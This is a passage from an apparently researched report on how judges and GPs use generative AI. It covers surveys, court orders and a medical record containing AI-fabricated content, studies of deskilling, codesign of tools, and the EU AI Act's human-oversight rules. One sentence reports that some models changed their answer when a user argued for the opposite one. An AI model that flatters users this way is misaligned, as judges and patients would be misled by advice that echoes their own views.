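The guidance in England and Wales advises judges not to use these tools for legal research. The American judges, however, mostly chose tools made for lawyers, which can draw on a database of real cases. Of these judges, 38% had used Westlaw's AI research features and 29% had used ChatGPT.

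Regular use was much more common in the control group of the JudgeGPT trial, but those judges had volunteered for a technology course, so they are a poor guide to Pakistani judges in general.

### What happens in the judge's office

Federal judges work with law clerks, usually recent graduates who research and draft for them. A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, including 7% who encouraged it. 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without a formal ban, 24% had no official policy, and the rest had no staff.

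These labels are imprecise, so a count of formal bans is a poor guide to what clerks may do. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw. Another, who "permitted and encouraged" it, allowed it only in Westlaw or Lexis, and only for summarising large amounts of material.

Judges also reported more use of AI for legal research by their staff (40%) than by themselves. The staff figure may be an underestimate, because several judges said they did not know what their staff did. About 39% remembered the court administration offering them training in AI, and roughly three-quarters of those had attended.

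Of them, 44% were optimistic about AI in the courts and 42% were concerned. Even some of the optimists did not want to use it to decide cases. They often complained that people without lawyers now file long, professional-looking documents that turn out to be baseless, which adds to the work that AI is supposed to reduce.

### Early adopters and unrecorded use

The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* gives more detail about how judges check the output. It summarises 13 one-hour interviews with judges in ten states, held in October and November 2025. All 13 used generative AI, but the interviewers chose judges known as early adopters, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common its use is among judges. The Center partnered on the project with the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of the company that sells Westlaw.

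Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges it covered mainly used AI tools for low-risk work such as speeches and training materials. Some had tried using them to summarise filings, prepare questions for lawyers or, only after deciding the case themselves, draft opinions. Several compared the model to an intern and asked it only questions whose general answer they already knew.

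That habit makes errors easier to notice but removes much of the benefit. Many of the 13 had come across an invented case or a wrong description of a real one. Several had stopped using the tools for legal research because checking the answers took as much time as the tools saved. Their experience supports Satterthwaite's argument about verification, at least for this task.

Outside the United States, the figures are harder to compare. A law firm's note, Justen (2026), reports that about half of the judges and court staff in a 2024 Brazilian survey had some experience with generative AI. Trying a chatbot once would count as experience, so the figure may be a poor measure of regular use at work. *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* (Mach, 2026) relies on answers from courts as institutions, which can report only the uses they know about. In England and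 Wales, the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) warns that judges' informal use takes place outside any pilot or evaluation.

### GPs' notes and GPs' diagnoses

Blease and colleagues have run the longest series of surveys of general practitioners. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (2024) reported that 20% of 1,006 British GPs used generative AI tools in clinical practice. A repeat survey in January 2025 found that 25% did. The participants belonged to Doctors.net.uk, an online network, and may be more comfortable with software than other GPs. The survey closed once about 1,000 had answered, so it has no response rate comparable to that of the federal judges.

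Among the users in the 2025 survey, 35% used the tools to write notes or other documents and 27% asked for possible diagnoses. One in four GPs used the tools, so if those shares hold for all users, roughly 7% of GPs used a language model for help with diagnosis. Almost all of the GPs said they had received no professional training in the tools.

A larger survey of 2,108 GPs, published in December 2025 by the Royal College of GPs and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, found overall use of 28%. Of those users, 57% got help with notes and clinical documents. Many note-taking tools listen to the consultation and draft a record for the GP to approve. The college has more than 50,000 members, so the respondents were a small minority, and they may have had a particular interest in the subject.

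A GP who accepts a drafted note still makes the diagnosis, so combining note drafting and advice in one adoption figure exaggerates how much advice GPs take. Notes can still affect later decisions, though. If the software writes that a patient has no chest pain when she said nothing about it, the next doctor may rule out a heart problem because of that sentence.

### Four court orders

Two of the best-documented failures involve Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, the judges whose admissions preceded the American survey. Staff of both judges used AI to help draft orders that turned out to contain errors. The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. PYMNTS, a trade news site, also recounts the incidents, citing Reuters, but doesn't name the judges.

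In June 2025 Judge Neals refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. His opinion misstated the outcomes of some cases he cited and attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Neals had a policy against this but had communicated it only verbally. His chambers also skipped its usual review of the draft. CorMedix's lawyers wrote to him about the errors, and he withdrew the opinion just over three weeks after issuing it.

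In July 2025, Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. It named plaintiffs who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and relied on statements from people who had given no evidence. A law clerk had used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to help draft the order from information in the court file. The court published the draft before the normal review. When the state's lawyers asked about the errors, Wingate replaced the order and at first called the errors clerical. He explained AI's role only after Grassley's inquiry.

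Neals's intern broke the rule against using the tool, but a citation check would still have caught the errors. Many of the errors in Wingate's order concerned the parties and the evidence, so to catch them someone had to compare the draft with the court file as well as check the citations.

False citations can also reach an order through a party. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order in a divorce dispute that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on two cases that do not exist. The wife appealed, and the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeal court suspected AI but could not confirm it. Courts often ask the winning lawyer to draft the order, so a ban on AI in a judge's own chambers does not keep false citations out of her orders if she signs such drafts without looking up the cases.

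In India, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada used an AI tool and cited four nonexistent rulings in a property dispute. She said she had never used such a tool before and had believed the rulings were real. The state's High Court let her decision stand because it thought she had applied the right legal principles. India's Supreme Court took a stricter view in early 2026, saying that a decision based on invented rulings would be misconduct and not just a mistake. The disagreement is about whether a litigant is owed only the right result or also real reasons for it.

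In all four cases, the losing side found the errors, and the winner had no motive to complain. One federal judge in the American survey, who has had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time, wrote that he or she was unlikely to notice invented cases in lawyers' filings unless opposing lawyers pointed them out. If the losing side has no lawyer or does not turn up, probably nobody will notice the errors.

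Some errors never become public because someone catches them first. Another judge in the survey had a clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI memo were fake. A third judge had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

### A false diagnosis in a London record

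Comparable public cases from general practice are rare. Fortune reported one in July 2025. A London practice used Annie, an AI tool made by the company Anima, to summarise medical documents. One patient had been treated for tonsillitis, but his summary wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease. It also included an invented hospital at an address in "Health City".

A member of staff had to review each summary before saving it. The reviewer noticed the mistakes but, according to the practice, became distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The error surfaced when the patient received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. He seems to have come to no harm, although a doctor treating him in an emergency might have relied on the false record.

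A policy that requires a human to review each summary would not have prevented this, because the practice already had one and the reviewer did the difficult part, which was rejecting the summary. Software that deleted the rejected version, or asked for confirmation before saving an unedited one, might have. The case also shows why "only notes" is not a safe category, since the tool gave the patient a diagnosis while summarising a document.

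### Why medical errors stay hidden

A fabricated citation is unusually easy to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the case exists, and a judge's reasoning can't plausibly explain citing one that doesn't. A missed diagnosis is harder to attribute to a language model, because it may look like an ordinary mistake or a reasonable judgement that turned out badly, and doctors made both before language models existed.

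Court orders are also usually public, while medical records are confidential. A patient may not know that the GP consulted a model, and seldom sees its output. Practices that discover an error normally report it through channels that journalists and researchers can't search. As in the Kenyan trial, many patients recover despite a mistake, while some harm appears only years later.

The shortage of reported medical incidents is weak evidence of safety. Agweyu and colleagues found AI Consult's potentially harmful advice only because physicians read well over a thousand records, which few practices would do without a research grant.

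Reported legal incidents also give a distorted picture. They mostly involve invented cases and quotations because lawyers can easily expose these. If a model's summary leaves out a tenant's best argument and the judge never considers it, the order may contain no false statement that would reveal the omission.

### From incidents to a rate

Neither the surveys nor the incidents can show how often a tool leads to a bad decision. The number of failures that become public is the product of four quantities:

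public failures = uses × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that nobody catches × share of those that become public

Courts where judges miss very different shares of models' errors can have the same number of publicly reported failures. Suppose that judges consult models 100,000 times in a year and that 5% of the answers contain a serious error. If the judges miss 2% of those 5,000 errors, 100 get into their orders, and if a tenth of those become public, newspapers report ten failures. If the judges miss 20% of the errors, 1,000 get into orders, but newspapers still report ten if only one in a hundred becomes public.

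Surveys give only a rough idea of how much people use AI, and they don't show how often it fails. A judge who uses AI "weekly" might ask one question a week or 50. The interviews show that many early adopters have encountered a fabricated case, but not how many each has encountered.

A court could estimate its error rate per order by checking every citation and quotation in a random sample of its orders. Some errors would be human, so it could check a sample from before 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, for comparison. To calculate a rate per use of AI, it would also need records of what judges asked. CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a report from Brazil's National Council of Justice, argues for court-provided tools partly because these tools keep such records and allow regular evaluation. Banning AI without providing an alternative may push its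 use onto personal phones, where the court has no records.

### Whether unaided skill declines

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), published in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The 19 specialists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the software, the date of each examination determined whether the doctors used it.

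The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it persisted after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors.

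This is a large drop in three months, and deskilling may not explain all of it. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software for a period, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the centres were busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with the software, compared with 795 before, and doctors find fewer growths when they are tired or hurried.

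The examinations with the software also point to another cause. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Software of this kind normally raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have become less attentive in all their examinations, with or without help. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

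Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their ability to recognise an adenoma. They may have become used to waiting for the software to highlight one, and so searched less actively without it. Practice without the software might reverse this habit quickly. The result also concerns a visual search that specialists repeat many times a week, which has little in common with a GP reading a list of possible diagnoses or a judge asking about a limitation period.

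Evidence of this kind about GPs and judges is scarce. The closest is the fall in red alerts among the Kenyan clinical officers, which tentatively suggests the opposite. Judges have so far mostly expressed worry. One early adopter told the interviewers about "cognitive atrophy", and a federal judge wrote that judges and clerks need "a diet of research and analysis" to keep their critical thinking.

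Much of the judges' concern was about younger lawyers and students, who may never acquire the skill. A study comparing the same people before and after would miss this, because beginners have no earlier performance to decline from. This matters to judges because their clerks do much of the checking. One respondent, married to a teacher who sees students losing the ability to write for themselves, pointed out that the undergraduates of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030.

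## Designing the tools with judges, doctors and the people they serve

Most of the judges and GPs in these surveys use tools that somebody else designed. Participatory design, or codesign, involves them in the design, sometimes along with the patients and litigants the tool will affect. A clinician who takes part can point out, for example, that the tool keeps recommending a test her clinic doesn't have. It is harder to establish whether her involvement also makes the tool safer.

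### Three degrees of influence

In the weakest form of participation, designers ask people for their opinions and then decide what to do. In a stronger form, participants change the tool by moving an alert, rejecting a layout or helping to write the standard for testing it. In the strongest form, they have a say in whether to build the tool at all. A team with a budget and a deadline has little reason to offer this.

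Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022), in *An Uncommon Task*, trace the approach partly to early Scandinavian projects on technologies that would affect workers' conditions and skills. Computer scientists know more about the technology than most other participants, which gives them power over the result. Mock-ups and prototypes reduce this advantage because people can criticise them without learning technical language. But Delgado and colleagues point out that researchers also use these techniques to make people comfortable with a system that is already largely designed, in which case a GP might influence only minor details, such as the colours.

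Designers usually begin with interviews or focus groups, in which people must imagine a tool they have never used. A prototype gives them something concrete to react to. Designers can also shadow people at work, which may reveal problems that nobody thought to mention. When participants help write the evaluation criteria, they influence which errors the team counts and tries to fix.

### What users changed in Kenya and Pakistan

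Clinicians at Penda Health had a large influence on when AI Consult interrupts them. Korom and colleagues report that Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. That was too late to change a plan the patient had already heard, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician leaves a field in the record. In testing, dismissing a red alert also counted as leaving a field, so the software checked half-written notes and produced another alert. Engineers fixed this by no longer counting that click.

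Testing also led to the three colours. The first design had only red pop-ups, and Penda added the yellow bell to tell clinicians about less serious problems without interrupting them. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick saved them time, but they could mistake it for approval.

Penda also made the red alerts for incomplete patient histories more lenient. Korom and colleagues concede that the missing items were "not unreasonable", but say that acting on all of them would have changed local note-taking too drastically. After the launch, surveys and online discussions with clinicians helped Penda stop the tool from requesting tests that its clinics could not do. Staff who shadowed clinicians at every clinic found that the tool responded too slowly, a problem that earlier testing had missed.

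Sometimes Penda changed the clinicians' habits instead of the tool. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when the advice came too late, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Clinicians influenced the timing and the thresholds, but Penda's leaders decided to introduce the tool and to rank clinicians by how they responded to it. Korom and colleagues mention no patients in their account of the design process.

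Close involvement in a tool's design doesn't replace an independent safety review. Penda's own quality team examined 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and rated none of its advice unsafe, which encouraged Penda to continue. The later review by physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. At that rate, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 0.03% chance of containing no such case, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for what counts as harmful.

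In Pakistan, the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges, tested JudgeGPT before its release and helped develop the accompanying training courses. Mehmood and colleagues report that only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models beforehand. Partly for that reason, focus groups with judges led the researchers to pair access with training.

The academy influenced the experiment as well as the tool. Demand for JudgeGPT was high, so the academy asked the researchers to put more judges in the group that received both the tool and targeted training. That group became more than six times as large as either of the others. This met more of the demand, but the small comparison groups made some of the trial's estimates less precise. Individual judges have less influence over the finished tool because they cannot see or edit the standing instructions that JudgeGPT receives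 with every question.

### Choosing what to build

*Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (Carra, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes a working group of 30 people that Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland consulted before it had settled on a tool. The group met monthly for six months and included clinical staff from 11 departments, nursing and medical directors, patient advocates, lawyers and IT staff. Members suggested uses for language models, agreed on criteria and answered a survey, in which a chatbot to help with clinical decisions came first. The chatbot dropped to fourth when they discussed the seven most popular ideas in detail and then ranked them anonymously on six criteria.

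The group ranked the chatbot first for quality of care but last for safety, so its overall rank depends heavily on how much safety counts. Carra and colleagues added the six ranks with equal weight. The last two columns of the table show the totals recalculated without safety and with safety counted twice, and lower totals are better.

| Proposed use | Rank for quality of care | Rank for safety | Published total | Total without safety | Total with safety counted twice |
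|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying incident reports | 2 | 1 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Summarising documents in plain language for patients | 5 | 2 | 19 | 17 | 21 |
| Drafting discharge letters | 7 | 6 | 22 | 16 | 28 |
| Chatbot for clinical decisions | 1 | 7 | 23 | 16 | 30 |
| Summarising patients' histories | 6 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 28 |
| Analysing patients' complaints | 4 | 3 | 26 | 23 | 29 |
| Chatbot for medical education | 3 | 5 | 35 | 30 | 40 |

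The chatbot would tie for first place if safety were left out of the ranking, and come sixth if safety were counted twice. A hospital that lets staff rank the options but sets the weights itself therefore keeps much of the power over the result.

It is unclear how much of the group's added caution came from the discussion, because the questions also differed between the two rounds. The members had volunteered and may have been keener on language models than their colleagues. Their ranking was advice that the hospital could reject.

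Judges have taken part in a similar exercise, but only to give their opinions. For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three one-hour focus groups with 12 serving UK judges: five from the Supreme Court, one from the Court of Appeal, five from the High Court and one from the County Court.

Their answers suggest that different courts need different tools. Some appeal judges would happily let AI set out the facts, because a lower court has already established them and repeating them is tedious. In a trial court, finding the facts is the main part of the job, and the County Court judge wanted humans to keep doing it. A "summarise the facts" button could therefore save time in an appeal court but take over part of the decision in a trial court.

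One judge was certain that AI could save 10% of the working day by reading the paperwork and providing "a short summary and suggestion of what the right answer is". That might well save time, but the judge would see a proposed answer before forming a view. Another judge thought that AI could reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because the AI hasn't been given the judge's opinion. This no longer applies once the judge includes that opinion in a prompt, and in Suttle and Lillis's experiment, some models readily changed their answer when the user argued for the opposite one.

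The participants were also far from typical. Nearly half sat in the country's highest court, and only one sat in the County Court, which handles most small money claims. No magistrates or tribunal judges took part. Designers who relied on these focus groups would learn much more about writing careful judgments than about getting through a long list of short hearings.

### Who writes the test

Lawyers had more influence on an earlier kind of legal software. During discovery, a stage of American civil lawsuits, each side must give the other relevant documents. Lawyers traditionally read every document to decide whether it was relevant, which was extremely expensive when a large company was involved. From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted the Legal Track, a series of research exercises on automating this work. The software sorted documents and was much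 simpler than today's language models.

Delgado and colleagues studied the archives of a series of exercises evaluating software for lawyers, and interviewed the coordinators. The exercises were extended role-plays of a lawsuit, so lawyers learned what the software could do while computer scientists learned what lawyers needed from it. Lawyers largely set the goals of the evaluation, and the organisers refused to simplify the task to make it easier for a computer. Trying to measure the software's performance also made lawyers ask how accurate their own manual review was.

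Lawyers first used this kind of software in a civil case in 2012. Since then, opposing parties have negotiated or fought over its use in scores of cases, and the rulings have helped shape the rules. This gave the parties some say in how the software is used in their own lawsuit, even if they had no part in designing it. Delgado and colleagues chose the Legal Track because the collaboration worked unusually well, so it is an example of what is possible rather than a typical case.

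Such collaboration takes a lot of experts' time. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher joined a team at an American university for 12 weeks to observe its work. The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise university teachers. They wanted teaching experts to supply model conversations, but had to find workarounds to collect them. When they still had too few, they used data augmentation, which means creating extra examples from the limited material available.

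The experts also helped write the marking criteria, and the team then divided the marking between experts, developers and a language model. Some experts grew tired of repetitive tasks or knew too little about AI to write criteria easily. Others were uneasy about their knowledge becoming part of the training data. They continued partly because they trusted the university and wanted to shape a tool for their own community.

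The project was outside law and medicine, but judges and GPs probably have even less time to spare. Letting a model do most of the marking would save time, but the model could approve errors that an expert would reject. In the study of European human-rights cases, for example, models were too generous when grading reasoning about proportionality. A team with only a few hours of a judge's time would probably do better to ask her which errors are serious and have her check a sample of the model's marks than to have her mark hundreds of routine answers.

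### What patients ask for, and where litigants could help

Patients raise questions that doctors and developers may not. For *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 18 people with several long-term conditions in early 2024. The researchers showed them the case of "Janet", a fictional patient choosing an antidepressant, and a prototype screen that predicted how each drug would affect her other conditions. The prototype was not a language model, but many of the patients' concerns apply to language models too.

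Many participants found it useful. They wanted plain words instead of abbreviations such as "eGFR", colours everyone could read, and a doctor to explain the results. Several doubted that a ten-minute appointment was long enough, and some suggested sending patients the information beforehand. They also asked where the data came from, whether drug companies had influenced it, and whether the real aim was to save money. One man wondered whether doctors would feel pressured "to conform to the given algorithm". Satterthwaite has a similar worry about judges.

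These 18 people can't represent all patients. None was under 40, 14 were White British, and no carers took part, although they were eligible. Participants worried that the tool would not help people who speak little English, but designers still need to ask those people directly. A separate advisory group of nine people with experience of long-term conditions helped prepare the interviews and interpret the findings, so it mainly influenced the research, not the tool.

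Litigants had no such role in the court projects described here. Mehmood and colleagues don't mention them in their account of building JudgeGPT, and in the UK focus groups, judges spoke on their behalf. One judge said that a trial lets the loser say, "I had a fair hearing. I understand why I lost." Many losing litigants may feel that way, but they are better placed than a judge to say so. Solovey and colleagues suggest that a future trial of AI in courts could measure litigants' satisfaction and whether they thought the process was fair.

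Involving litigants in design is harder than involving patients, because litigants want opposite things from the same court. A company that owns hundreds of flats can send someone to every workshop, while a tenant may go to court once in her life. If designers just invite "court users", they will hear mostly from such companies. They could instead pay tenants to take part after their cases have ended, along with lawyers who represent tenants.

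Litigants and patients would be especially useful for testing summaries. A tenant can tell whether a model left out the point in her written submission that mattered most to her, which a judge who reads only the summary cannot do. The London patient whose record wrongly listed diabetes could probably have spotted the mistake as soon as he saw the summary.

### Codesigned, but compared with what?

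Li and colleagues gave patients a larger part in the design than any of these projects did. Twenty patients and carers and 16 community health workers in China helped create P&P Care, a chatbot that patients use themselves to talk through health problems. Participants and researchers sometimes swapped roles; for example, community members defined what would count as success, while researchers acted as patients to try existing chatbots.

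This process changed the product. In a pilot in Beijing, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, so the team added speech recognition. In mountainous areas, poor internet connections meant that only four of ten people completed a consultation, so engineers made some functions work offline. Older people wanted help starting a conversation, and the team made video lessons of up to 30 seconds each.

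The team then ran a randomised trial and analysed results for 2,113 people from 11 provinces. Everyone used the codesigned chatbot, and about half took the video lessons first. Raters scored each conversation on how well it showed the person's awareness of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

The trial therefore tested the lessons rather than codesign. No group used a chatbot designed in the ordinary way, and none received usual care, because doctors were scarce and reluctant to have their consultations recorded. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, an article by members of the team, credits the codesigned system with improving health awareness and describes a "shift in power and capability". The trial can't support the first claim, and its main outcome did not measure power.

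Li and colleagues also report no hallucinations in the chatbot's responses across more than 21,000 conversational turns. This is surprising for a model as small as GPT-4o mini, given that physicians found hallucinations in AI Consult's advice. An independent review of the conversations would make the claim more convincing.

A related project comes closer to testing codesign. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with patients, health workers and hospital managers to design PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a report for the doctor. In a randomised trial with 2,069 patients, consultations averaged 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes when they had not. Because doctors in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age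 and sex, the trial shows the effect of having PreA but not whether designing it with local people made a difference.

Before the trial, the researchers ran a simulation comparing the codesigned PreA with a version of the model that they had also fine-tuned, or trained further, on real conversations between local doctors and patients. The codesigned version did better, and Tao and colleagues conclude that codesign is more effective than passively collecting local data. However, they describe the second version as the same model with additional training. If both versions started from the codesigned tool, the simulation shows that training on the local conversations made it worse, not that codesign had made it better. Testing codesign would require a version that local people had not helped to design.

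Tao and colleagues suspect that a model can learn the shortcuts and biases of overworked doctors from local conversations. Design workshops could carry the same risk, because clinicians may ask for a tool that fits how they already work, including the parts that need to change.

### Complaints that users cannot make

Users can complain only about problems they notice. A clinician remembers a false alarm because it interrupted her, but if she and the tool both miss a dangerous condition, she has no reason to complain. User feedback will therefore tend to reduce the number of alerts, even when a tool already gives too few. To correct for this, someone has to examine cases in which the tool gave no alert.

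Fewer alerts can make patients safer if clinicians act on a larger share of them. Suppose a strict setting produces 100 alerts about missing history, 20 of them important, and clinicians act on 30% of alerts, important or not. They fix six important problems. A more lenient setting produces 40 alerts, 14 of them important, so clinicians have to act on at least 43% to fix as many as before. If they act on 70%, they fix about ten. If they still act on only 30%, they fix about four, and the change they asked for has made patients less safe. Penda's decision to loosen its alerts could have had either effect.

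To test codesign fully, researchers would give several teams the same model and budget, and have only some of the teams work with users. The researchers would then measure how often people using each tool followed bad advice and how often they rejected good advice. This would be expensive because each tool counts as only one data point, however many patients take part, so the test would need many tools.

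Testing individual changes would be much cheaper. A clinic could randomly give some clinicians the strict alerts and others the lenient ones, then have a second doctor examine a sample of their patients. A court could test the UK judge's idea on closed cases by showing some judges the summary with a suggested answer and others the summary alone. Clinicians and judges could propose the changes, and patients and litigants could help decide which harms to count.

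## Rules that require a human decision

Courts and health regulators mostly agree that a person must make the final decision. Their rules differ over what that person has to check, what the supplier has to build, and who learns that a model was involved. The rules also tend to assume that people have time to check the output, can recognise an error in it, and can disagree with it without being penalised.

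### Court tools under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to particular cases. Under Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Tools for purely ancillary tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not classed as high-risk.

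The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples on both sides of the line. The table sorts some of them by the five kinds of help.

| Kind of help | High-risk | Outside the category or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Searching by keyword or area of law |
| Summarising | Possibly, picking out the key arguments from a hearing transcript | Building a timeline of events from the evidence |
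| Drafting | Writing the reasoning or the decision, even in small claims | Improving the style of a judgment the judge has written |
| Proposing an outcome | Suggesting text for a decision based on similar past cases | No example given |
| Criticising a draft | Suggesting how to answer a factual question | Listing facts in the file that the judge's draft does not address |

The last row gives suppliers a reason to build critics instead of advisers, because a tool that only points out gaps in a finished draft is exempt from most of the duties. The exemption for timelines is harder to defend. The Commission treats a timeline as a way of organising evidence without evaluating it, but software that selects the events is also evaluating which ones matter.

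The classification also depends on a system's intended use. Many judges use general chatbots on their own initiative, but these were not built for courts, so their makers may owe none of these duties. How systems are classified may also change. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines in May and June 2026, according to a note by the law firm William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

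### Awareness of automation bias

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the Act's rule on human oversight. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any situation. The system must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection against it. Planted errors lowered the scores of the doctors in Lahore despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty of awareness is hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a warning appears on the screen, but not that a judge thought about it.

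The Act also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not mention time, though a generous reading of "support" could include it. A court could probably comply by training its judges and confirming their authority to reject a draft, while giving them only ten minutes a case.

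The Act does not require a second person to review a draft judgment, but it is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it.

A 2026 amendment also softened the Act's rule on training. Suppliers and deployers must "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

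### Later dates, and a different route for medical software

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as court tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duties apply to systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A drafting tool that a court installs in November 2027 and leaves largely unchanged could therefore run for more than two and a half years without a legal duty of human oversight under the Act. However, suppliers often replace their models, and it is unclear how different a new model must be to count as a significant change.

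Medical software is normally high-risk under Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, if it meets two conditions. It must be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product must require an outside body to assess it before sale. The law firm Hogan Lovells shows how official EU guidance applies this test to medical devices. Devices in Classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, but ordinary Class I devices, the lowest-risk group, are not high-risk by this route because they need no outside assessment. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* reports that most medical AI falls into Class IIa or above.

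The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit several duties on medical software, including human oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

Patients also have a weaker right than litigants to be told that a system was used. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. This covers a litigant whose judge uses a drafting tool, but not usually a patient whose GP uses diagnostic software, because most such software is high-risk under the rules for products, not as a listed use. Other laws may still require the GP to tell the patient.

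### What courts tell their judges

Outside the Act, the rules for judges range from advice to binding orders. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues guidance that also covers clerks and other staff. The Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated interim guidance to federal courts in July 2025. UNESCO's non-binding guidelines for courts and tribunals, published later that year, set out 15 principles, including human oversight and transparent use.

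In April 2025, while deciding a rent dispute, Pakistan's Supreme Court approved of AI for research, drafting and "decision making support", but held that it must never replace judicial decision-making (Dawn, *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency*, 2025). The court left the detailed limits to two national bodies, sending them the judgment so that they could prepare guidelines (Malik, *SC seeks AI use to enhance efficiency*, 2025).

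A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, put questions to ChatGPT in a case about whether an autistic child was entitled to free treatment, and included the answers in his ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of the right to a fair process, because the judge had made his decision and worked out his reasons before he consulted the chatbot. The court also held that judges must be open about when and how they use such tools.

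| Source | Tasks | Checking | Telling the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Summaries and administration; not legal research or analysis | Check all output before relying on it, and read the underlying documents | No general duty |
| US federal courts | Experiments allowed; caution against delegating core judicial functions | Verify all output independently | Consider whether to disclose |
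| Pakistan's Supreme Court | Research, drafting and decision support | Verify every reference | Left to future guidelines |
| Colombia's Constitutional Court | Support, but not the judge's reasoning or assessment of evidence | Check that the information is reliable | Required |

The Pakistani ruling shows how much work checking can involve. *Pakistan's top court urges AI guidelines to improve judicial efficiency* (Abbasi) reports that the judges cited a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its legal answers, and so recommended a "trust-but-verify" approach. At that error rate, a judge would have little reason to trust an answer before checking it. JudgeGPT may hallucinate much less because it searches real rulings first, but its trial did not measure this.

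The English guidance is unusually specific about confidentiality. Judges should use work devices, treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published, switch off the chat history where they can, and report any accidental disclosure of personal data. These rules are easier to follow than the duty to check the chatbot's answers, because a judge knows when she is typing a litigant's name but may not notice that an answer is wrong.

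The guidance is less even-handed about disclosure. If a litigant without a lawyer appears to have used a chatbot, the judge may ask about it and what checks the litigant made. The judge, however, is not generally obliged to tell the litigant about her own preparatory work. Defenders can fairly say that judges have never had to list the books they read or the colleagues they talked to. But a chatbot can give a judge several paragraphs of finished reasoning that the parties have had no chance to answer, which a colleague's remark usually does not.

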